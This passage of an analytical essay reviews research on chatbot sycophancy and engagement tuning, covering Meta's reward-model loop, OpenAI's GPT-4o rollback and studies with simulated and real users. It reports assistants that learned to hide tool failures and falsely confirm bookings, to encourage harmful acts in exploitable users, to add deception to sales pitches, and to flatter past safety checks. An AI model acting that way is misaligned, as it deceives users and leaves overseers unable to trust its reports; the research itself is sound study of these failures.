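Meta ran that kind of loop for over a year. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, Meta sampled recent conversations, had annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they were, trained reward models on the rankings, and used those models to train the next version of the chatbot. It then compared the new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test, typically giving each 10% of traffic.

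Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much they used them if they used them at all. Some of the gain came from pictures rather than wording. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, and letting the model send pictures unasked contributed to a further 2.1%.

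But the wording also changed between the first version and the last. Replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% of the total, and preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. Needless refusals in ordinary user traffic dropped from over 20% to under 5%. For a character on Instagram, these may all be improvements. A debt assistant might also be better if it lectured less, unless it did so by no longer bringing up the debt. Meta's tone measures do not distinguish deserved encouragement from flattery.

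Version 12 was the one failure, leaving breadth flat and cutting depth by 2.9%. One of Meta's two reward models, trained on public conversations, scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. The other, trained on conversations with staff and contractors, did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot to a point where the scores were no longer reliable. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and Meta caught it because the problem reduced engagement, which Meta was already measuring. If a lender's assistant gained engagement while repayment plans failed, the same A/B test would count it as a success.

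One of Meta's results suggests that engagement tuning need not make a chatbot less obedient to instructions. When testers mildly provoked the characters, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Most of that fall came before the public launch, with version 7 already at 7.5%. Violations fell because annotators marked them and rewrote bad replies alongside their work on engagement, so Meta was in effect tuning for both. On a broader set of conversations, violations fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions. A deployer can evidently raise engagement and obedience together if it works on both, but it shouldn't expect tuning for engagement alone to improve obedience.

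Skills that nobody was tuning for did decline. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from, and 66.6% on a test of basic programming, compared with 86.0%. Its general knowledge score fell by about four points. Extensive training on social chat might cause these losses even without tuning for engagement, but a lender would still want to know about them before using the model to calculate interest.

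Meta also tried training directly on what users did, as Chai had done, and decided against it. Users tended to give a thumbs-up when the chatbot thanked them or wished them good night at the end of a conversation, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learned to favour flattery. Users also skipped over clarifying questions and rewarded the concrete answers that followed, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. That second bias would have lowered the score of the careful reply about the café, which ended with a question about whether the borrower could see the accounts. Meta used these predictions only as an extra score when choosing training examples, and kept them out of reinforcement learning.

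### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI included users' thumbs-up clicks in the reward used to train the model. The updated model flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had described ChatGPT's goal as helping people explore ideas and make decisions, so the update made ChatGPT worse by OpenAI's own standard.

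OpenAI explained that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how small a change can be enough to favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a plain reply one point above a flattering one, and users' clicks score the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If clicks make up 30% of the total reward, the plain reply leads by a quarter of a point, but at 50% the flattering reply leads by the same amount. Under the earlier formula for an ideally trained chatbot, with the penalty β at 0.25 and flattery starting at 20% of replies, the 30% weight would cut flattery to about 8% and the 50% weight would raise it to about 40%.

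The automated evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users and launch. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that this had been a mistake, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

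In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it published a fuller account, announcing that behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also said that it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

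OpenAI's account is strong evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can drift while its approval figures look good, since the company had every reason to prefer a less embarrassing story. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says only that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It has not published a comparison with the same update trained without that feedback. Fortune (2025) reported another possible cause. A well-known hacker claimed to have extracted hidden instructions telling ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI reduced the problem by rewriting ChatGPT's instructions, but that would have helped whether or not the original wording caused the behaviour.

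### What OpenAI did with user signals afterwards

The trouble may have started before the April update, so a reward added in April may not be the whole explanation. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one of the first signs came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did.

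The same New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, but managers overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI's own account mentions positive signals from users but does not single out return visits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further and describes deliberate optimisation to boost interaction rates.

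A Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 describes another way users' preferences got into the model. ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to ziyunli's notes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. People liked early versions trained heavily this way better, even though those versions did not improve much on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning.

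In an internal memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interprets this as a decision to pursue engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. Altman may not have meant that, because user signals can also show that an answer was wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of users who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that customers can now choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

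### A booking assistant that hides its failures

Researchers outside the companies cannot run A/B tests on millions of people, so some train chatbots on simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highly rated replies and away from the poorly rated ones.

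In one setting, the chatbot was a booking assistant whose booking tool always returned an error. The simulated user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant soon stopped mentioning it. In some conversations it said the booking had succeeded. In others it kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. The same problem could arise wherever an assistant acts out of the customer's sight. For example, a lender's assistant that failed to set up a direct debit would get a better rating that day if it said the setup had worked.

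In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted by things such as drugs or theft. Most of the simulated users rewarded good advice, a few rewarded encouragement to give in, and background text hinted at each user's character. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encouraged them, while advising everyone else properly. At that rate, 200 of a lender's 10,000 borrowers would get harmful replies, and the average would barely change.

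Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour hardly fell. The resulting models did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so they looked safer than they were. Those tests were weak detectors anyway, since the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were exploitable. Second, the researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking case it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter detected less reliably.

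### Sales pitches and a bargain that does not always hold

El and Zou (2025) ran the commercial version of this experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people. Each audience member chose between two pitches for the same product, and the model trained on the winner. El and Zou call this rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each pitch. A separate model then checked the results for false or harmful content.

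The abstract says that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those two numbers come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3% is for rejection fine-tuning, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and its 14.0% is for text feedback, under which the sales gain was 5.9%. The "sales" are also head-to-head contests, of which the trained model won about 56% where an even match would give 50%. The absolute rates put the harm in proportion:

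| Task and model | Flagged before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback | Extra contests won, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 0.08 and 0.52 |
| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | 6.26 and 5.93 |
| Disinformation in posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 5.44 and 7.51 |
| Disinformation in posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | 2.82 and 2.43 |

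El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products. If each product had one pitch, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 (2.28%) to about 27 (2.60%), which could easily be chance. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without selling noticeably better. Llama's posts became both more engaging and more accurate. They had contained far more disinformation than Qwen's before training, but the two models were fairly close afterward.

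El and Zou compared trained models with their originals 20 times across the three tasks. Harmful content still increased in 18 of those comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The election results are more consistent than the sales results, with disinformation rising from 5.7% of messages to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. In one sales example, about a case for a sports watch, the original model left out the material, while the model trained with text feedback said it was silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

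### What simulated customers cannot show

Experiments with simulated users can show that a certain kind of feedback is enough to make a chatbot behave in a certain way, but not how many real customers give such feedback, because the researcher chooses in advance how many simulated users give it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users resemble the exploitable simulated ones. They also call one of their settings unrealistic, because its simulated users had a good experience whenever they took up a harmful habit.

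The other gap is that the simulated conversations are short. A simulated traveller rates the assistant after a message or two, without ever reaching the airport and finding there is no ticket. Real customers who find this out complain, leave or sue, which would eventually affect the deployer's measures. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but the training was too unstable to show much about whether training over longer conversations makes the problem better or worse.

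El and Zou showed human participants pairs of pitches from Llama, one written before training and one after. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which supports the claim that simulated audiences can predict what people find persuasive. But we can't tell from this result whether the buyers would have been satisfied with their purchases.

### When approval amplifies agreement

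Whether tuning makes a chatbot more sycophantic depends on what people reward, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the relationship. For example, a customer's question may reveal a mistaken belief, such as that minimum monthly payments will clear a credit card balance quickly. Before training, the chatbot agrees with probability p and otherwise corrects the customer. Under the earlier formula, training multiplies the probability of a reply with score r by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities.

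Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing replies, and M₀ its average over the correcting ones. After training, the agreeing share is pM₁ / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀). Subtracting p gives the change:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

Every factor except M₁ − M₀ is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the chatbot almost always corrects the mistake, so a moderate bias in the scores then raises agreement only slightly. The same bias has a larger effect when the chatbot corrects the mistake less consistently.

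When training is gentle, e^(r/β) is roughly 1 + r/β, and training favours the kind of reply with the higher average score. Under harder training, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, a particularly charming one, scores 4. Agreement has the lower average, at 0.4. With p at 20%, gentle training with a strong penalty (β = 10) reduces agreement slightly, to 19%, while harder training with a weak penalty (β = 1) raises it to 37%. A developer who tested only the gentle version would not see this increase. Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly as the number of drafts grows, because it also favours the kind of reply that is common among the top scores.

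The scores come from people's choices. With the standard reward model, the average gap in score between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds with which people prefer the agreeing one. This gap can be negative even when people choose agreement most of the time. If people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the agreeing reply is outrageous, they choose agreement 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds is about −0.09, so gentle training would push the chatbot towards correction.

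Shapira and colleagues added mistaken beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring reply from more drafts made the chatbot more sycophantic, while on the rest it made the chatbot less so. Optimisation therefore does not always increase sycophancy. The theory also assumes perfect training on unlimited data, which no company has.

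They suspect that sycophancy grows when the person who asks the question also judges the answer, because a customer with a mistaken belief will tend to favour a reply that agrees with it. A paid judge who never held the belief has less reason to. This conjecture matters a good deal to deployers because customers who click thumbs-up are always judging answers to their own questions.

### How strongly people reward agreement

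For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for this bias in three public datasets of people's choices between replies. They graded how far each reply agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose replies as if they had asked the question, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries to study differences in values. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie.

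Much of the preference for agreement was also justified, because the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that chatbots flatter us because we ask them to. But there were large exceptions. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement was stronger in the two datasets where judges were in the user's position, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would predict, but these datasets differ from the third in so many other ways that this is hardly a test. The Meta researchers did not train a chatbot on the data, so we don't know how much sycophancy these margins would produce.

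Having a language model judge replies against written criteria may not avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this approach with a small Llama model and 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. One set of criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them, although nobody had asked for flattery. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them and 37.9% for a neutral judge. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. A lender that tells its judge to reward "supportive" replies should probably define the term.

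The biggest effect in the study came from putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, with no training. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic and the questions invited flattery, so the average is not an estimate for real customers, but it is relevant to the case of the borrower whose assistant keeps notes.

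## Validating a poor decision

The argument's third premise is that validation raises engagement more than challenge or admitted doubt does. This is hard to test because validation ranges from "that sounds stressful" to "yes, spend your savings", and some of it misleads no one. Research published in 2026 distinguishes these kinds of validation and includes two large experiments with seemingly contradictory results on whether a flattering chatbot distorts people's decisions.

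### Feelings, views and actions

A chatbot could give the borrower with the café plan three different replies. "You sound excited about helping your friend" acknowledges a feeling without taking a position on the plan, and it would be just as true if the café closed within a year. "I can see why you want to back someone you trust, but I think the card is a better use for the money" is receptive to the borrower's view but disagrees with it. "Putting your savings into the café is a great move" endorses an action.

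*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) describes receptiveness, a term from social psychology, as language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. Receptive speakers hedge their claims, point out where they agree, acknowledge the other person's perspective and phrase things positively, but they don't have to change their position. In one of the paper's examples, a user likes a poem that the chatbot would otherwise judge to be bad. A receptive chatbot can say that it understands the appeal and still point out important flaws. A chatbot that just answers "I like the poem" is sycophantic even though it shows no warmth, because it has changed its judgment to suit the user.

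The friendly reply in the lender's case acknowledges the borrower's wish by saying it makes sense to want to be part of something, but it also endorses the plan with "What a generous plan!" *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026), a benchmark that scores sycophancy and acknowledgement separately, offers a practical test for such mixtures, which is to delete the sentence that most favours the user's view and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the flattery was minor. If the favoured claim is the whole point of the reply, the reply gets the worst score. Deleting the praise from the friendly reply leaves a disclaimer and an invitation to come back next week.

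The careful reply passes this test easily, but it might do less well at acknowledging what the borrower said. If the borrower had explained how much the friendship mattered, a reply that went straight to the café's accounts would have ignored that. An opening sentence about the friendship would fix this without changing any of the figures.

### A poor decision that belongs to the borrower

Suppose another borrower is keeping up with a repayment plan and wants to spend $2,000 on a holiday. Putting that money towards a card balance at 24% would save about $480 in interest over a year. The borrower knows this, can still make the monthly payments and wants to go anyway. This is a poor decision if the only goal is to get out of debt, but whether the holiday is worth the money depends on how much the borrower values it, which the assistant cannot know.

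Pulipaka and colleagues' rule for such cases is that a chatbot may give firm advice but should leave personal decisions with the user. It breaks the rule if it keeps insisting after the user has declined the advice, or makes further help conditional on a change of mind. The lender's assistant should therefore make sure the borrower has seen the $480 figure, and then rework the repayment plan around the holiday. It doesn't need to endorse the trip by saying "You deserve it!", but refusing to rework the plan until the borrower cancels would be worse.

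Helping with a poor decision can look like endorsing it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts encouraging a user to follow through, or helping them do so, among the ways a reply can affirm an action. On a measure like that, an assistant that reworked a user's plan might count as sycophantic even though it was doing its job.

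The borrower knows less about the café decision than about the holiday. They have not seen the café's accounts and may not have worked out that putting the savings toward the debt would cut the interest bill by $1,200. An assistant can hardly claim to respect a choice while withholding the main fact about it. If the borrower learns the figure and still wants to help the friend, the two cases become much more alike, although the café puts far more money at risk.

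### Tests that mistake tact for flattery

Many researchers measure sycophancy with ELEPHANT, a test built largely on posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. ELEPHANT counts a reply as socially sycophantic if it validates the poster, softens its criticism or accepts the poster's framing. Isley and colleagues argue that these are also signs of receptiveness, so the test may penalise chatbots for disagreeing politely.

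To check, the researchers scored replies that told the poster they were in the wrong for receptiveness and social sycophancy, adding a fourth measure for positive tone. The two scores had a correlation of 0.64. They then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rewrite the top human comments to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. The rewrites were 1.5 standard deviations more receptive, and their sycophancy scores rose sharply even though 97.9% of them kept the verdict that the poster was wrong.

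People preferred the rewritten replies in an experiment with 200 participants, who each compared original and rewritten replies to five posts. On a seven-point scale, they rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher than the blunt originals. The gain was 1.66 points among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain it. Rewriting the chatbots' replies raised ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already much more receptive than the human ones. Participants also expected the poster to be more likely to listen to the rewrites, but they were guessing about a stranger, and the experiment didn't measure whether posters actually listened.

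This weakens the third premise a little. If people return to a validating chatbot partly for its manner, a candid chatbot could copy the manner and keep its verdict. Doing so takes some care, as Isley and colleagues found when they measured whether a model's judgment shifts towards the user. They gave each model the same conflict in the user's own words and in a neutral third-person version, then compared how much fault it assigned:

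deference = share of cases where the user's own telling gets less blame + ½ × share where the blame is the same

A score of 0.5 means that the user's telling earned less blame as often as it earned more. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so on this measure they didn't favour the user. When the researchers told Claude to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, which means that cases where the user's telling earned less blame outnumbered those where it earned more by 12 in every hundred. The same instruction raised Gemini's score from 0.49 to 0.54. Both models largely avoided the problem when they wrote their answers first and then revised the wording to be more receptive, which left the scores at 0.48 and 0.50.

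A lender that tells its assistant to "be more understanding" could therefore change the advice along with the tone.

### How often chatbots endorse what people do

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, on three sets of messages: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts. They found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed the act in 47% of the statements.

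The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the general requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper's charts label each model with its difference from that figure. The average difference was 48, which would put the models at about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would put them at only about 58%. The figures for the three sets of messages (48, 51 and 47) also average about 49.

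The rates for general requests and harmful statements exclude replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. It explicitly approved of the harmful act in 47% of those 1,432 cases, or roughly one in ten of all 6,560. That is still a lot, given that some users had described forging a supervisor's signature or lying about when they had sent documents.

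The Reddit figure has a different weakness because it depends on the forum's verdict being correct, and people don't always agree with the forum. Participants in the experiment by Isley and colleagues disagreed in 27% of the cases where both the top Reddit comment and a chatbot had said the poster was in the wrong. Some of the chatbots' 51% may therefore be reasonable disagreement. But Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead, so the forum's peculiarities probably don't explain most of the figure.

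### What endorsement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, all based on posts where Reddit readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse users' actions or not to. The endorsing chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

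These are the estimated differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, in points on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying stated source (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
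| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more confident that they had been right and about 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were considerably larger in the imagined disputes, at 62% and 43% for being right and 28% and 21% for making amends. People may find it easier to change their minds about a stranger's quarrel than about their own, which would explain the difference. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

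Whether a reply approved of people's actions affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human style had no significant effect compared with a neutral, machine-like one. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written rather than human-written, but it influenced their judgment just as much. The lender's assistant begins its friendly reply about the café by praising the plan and then discloses that it is an AI. On this evidence, the disclosure would do little to offset the praise.

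The main gap in the experiments, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is the lack of a neutral condition. They found that participants often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral reply, or a group that talked to no chatbot, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The conflicts were also mild. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose ambiguous, low-stakes situations to limit distress and leave room for people to change their minds.

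### Flattering advice that narrowed the gap

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that decided without a chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues lacked. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or choosing how much to give a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first spent about three minutes discussing the decision with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

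The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's existing leaning, and it tended to agree with and flatter participants in all 30 tasks. If people took the chatbot's responses at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that this would happen.

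Instead, the two sides moved closer together. Without a chatbot, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. In tasks with a correct answer, it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant widening.

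The 0.22 may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone leaning towards one could only stay put or switch to the other, and even random confusion would bring the groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about those choices instead of the choices themselves, the narrowing fell to 0.13. Narrowing is also not always an improvement, since someone whose first instinct was right could end up worse off. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that the advice helped, because confusion can't explain it, though it covers only the tasks with a correct answer.

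Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. The data fit this explanation reasonably well. The two sides converged more when the chatbot mentioned more facts or a larger share of opposing arguments, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. These are correlations within the experiment, so they don't prove the explanation.

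The second chatbot's flattery did affect participants. With 77% of its considerations supporting the participant's leaning, it narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice, leaving the two sides about as far apart as if they had not used a chatbot.

### Why both results can hold

Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with no chatbot. In an invented example, borrowers rate their confidence in a risky plan at 5.0 out of 7 if they talk to nobody, 4.8 after talking to a typical, mildly flattering assistant, and 3.8 after talking to a critical one. Borrowers who talk to the flattering assistant are then 1 point more confident than those who talk to the critical one, but 0.2 points less confident than those who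 talk to nobody. Both findings would be correct, but a headline that reported only one could mislead.

The tasks differed as well. Someone estimating a tax bill can use the facts a chatbot supplies even if it also flatters them, but someone wondering whether to apologise to a sister already knows most of the facts and wants a judgment. Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence in their moral tasks too, but those involved small sums and strangers, with no relationship or reputation at stake. They accept that flattery may do more harm in quarrels and politics, where people's identities are involved.

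The studies also measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, most of which carried real payments. Apart from the letters, Cheng and colleagues recorded how right people felt and what they said they would do. People who feel vindicated after a chat may still apologise later.

The café case falls somewhere between these settings, because the interest rate is a fact that the assistant can supply, but turning down a friend is personal. The friendly reply gave no opposing considerations, whereas even the more flattering chatbot in the economists' experiment gave them 23% of the time. Even a borrower who was sceptical of praise could not have learned of any from the reply.

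The difference between the economists' two chatbots is the closest experimental match for drift in the lender's assistant. Comparing the assistant with no assistant is less useful, because it can be better than nothing and still much worse than it was last year. If the lender's tuning changed its assistant from something like the ordinary chatbot to something like the more flattering one, borrowers would lose most of the benefit they had been getting from its advice.

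### Does validation bring people back?

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct support for the third premise. In both the live chat and the first of the imagined disputes, people were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot that endorsed their actions than to the one that didn't. They also rated its replies higher and trusted it more. A company that chose between these chatbots based on user approval would pick the one that made users less willing to make amends.

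The economists' participants did not want even more flattery. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. About 65% of participants chose to keep the chatbot they had just used, and those who had used the more sycophantic one were 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so. This last difference is only marginally significant, and all three are tiny. But all three favor the less sycophantic chatbot, and with about 10,000 conversations, the experiment would probably have detected a strong preference for more flattery.

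Together, these results suggest that approval rises with validation up to about the level of today's typical chatbot, then levels off. A lender that tuned a candid assistant for approval could reasonably expect it to become more flattering. If the assistant was already as flattering as most, tuning might change it little. The premise is therefore partly right, but it doesn't mention that the effect levels off.

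Both studies asked people about their preferences after brief conversations, and neither tracked whether anyone came back. A longer experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), had 1,364 participants spend three weeks discussing personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. In every group, people were on average more inclined to take problems to friends and family than to an AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The effect was small (0.19 standard deviations), but it appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It also shows that validation can have an advantage over neutrality as well as over criticism.

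The statistical analysis linked the effect to feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a better mood. Greater certainty did not explain it. A receptive but candid assistant could also make people feel understood, which would be good news for the lender if it proved true. None of these experiments tested the rest of the premise, a chatbot that openly admits it doesn't know.

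### Passing a check while flattering the user

A deployer worried about flattery may assume its safety checks would catch it. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) examined this using 8,830 replies from eight Gemini models, versions 2.0 to 3.0, to prompts designed to tempt them into agreeing. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was itself one of the eight models and graded replies from 1 to 5 on sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. A reply passed if its refusal grade showed that it had declined the request or steered towards a legitimate alternative.

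Of the 8,830 replies, 1,658 (18.78%) passed but scored 3 or more on sycophancy. One answered a user who wanted to claim 90% of a house as a home office on a tax return and asked for support in protesting the rules. It offered to "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest" and discussed the clash between modern work and rigid tax rules. It passed because it didn't endorse the claim itself, but a human rater gave it the maximum score for sycophancy. Another reply compared a user who claimed to have invented a colour called Blellow to Leonardo da Vinci. It also passed, because inventing a colour is harmless and there was nothing to refuse.

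The pass-or-fail verdict accounted for only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores. It failed about 96% of the worst replies, those at levels 4 and 5, but passed about 94% of replies at level 3. Most of the flattery was in replies to harmless requests for approval or to bad reasoning, where a test of refusal has little to measure. A lender's customers would mostly send messages like these. The borrower with the café plan asked for nothing forbidden, so a check that looked only for forbidden help would pass both replies.

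The exact percentage is less certain than the mechanism. The prompts were adversarial, and two-thirds of the replies came from models instructed to challenge false claims, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary use. The main judge had also produced 1,050 of the replies. Five people checked 73 of the replies, but four of them were Keough and three family members. Almost all of the 1,658 replies were at level 3, where four AI judges disagreed most, with an average spread of 1.66 points on the same reply. Keough also treats phrases such as "I understand your perspective" as possible signs of moderate sycophancy, while Isley and colleagues would call some of those replies receptive.

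Keough's simplest remedy, an instruction to put objective truth above agreement, cut the average sycophancy score for users demanding praise from 3.27 to 1.28. A more elaborate procedure, which made models reason through several steps before answering, did worse in seven of the eight.

### Measurements from late 2026

Newer models still flatter people, but how much they do so depends heavily on the test. In September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. One language model played a user who repeated requests, appealed to experience or pushed back, and another graded the transcripts. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of the 390 conversations that targeted sycophancy, Grok 4.6 in 26.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Five of the eight models were sycophantic in roughly half or more of these conversations.

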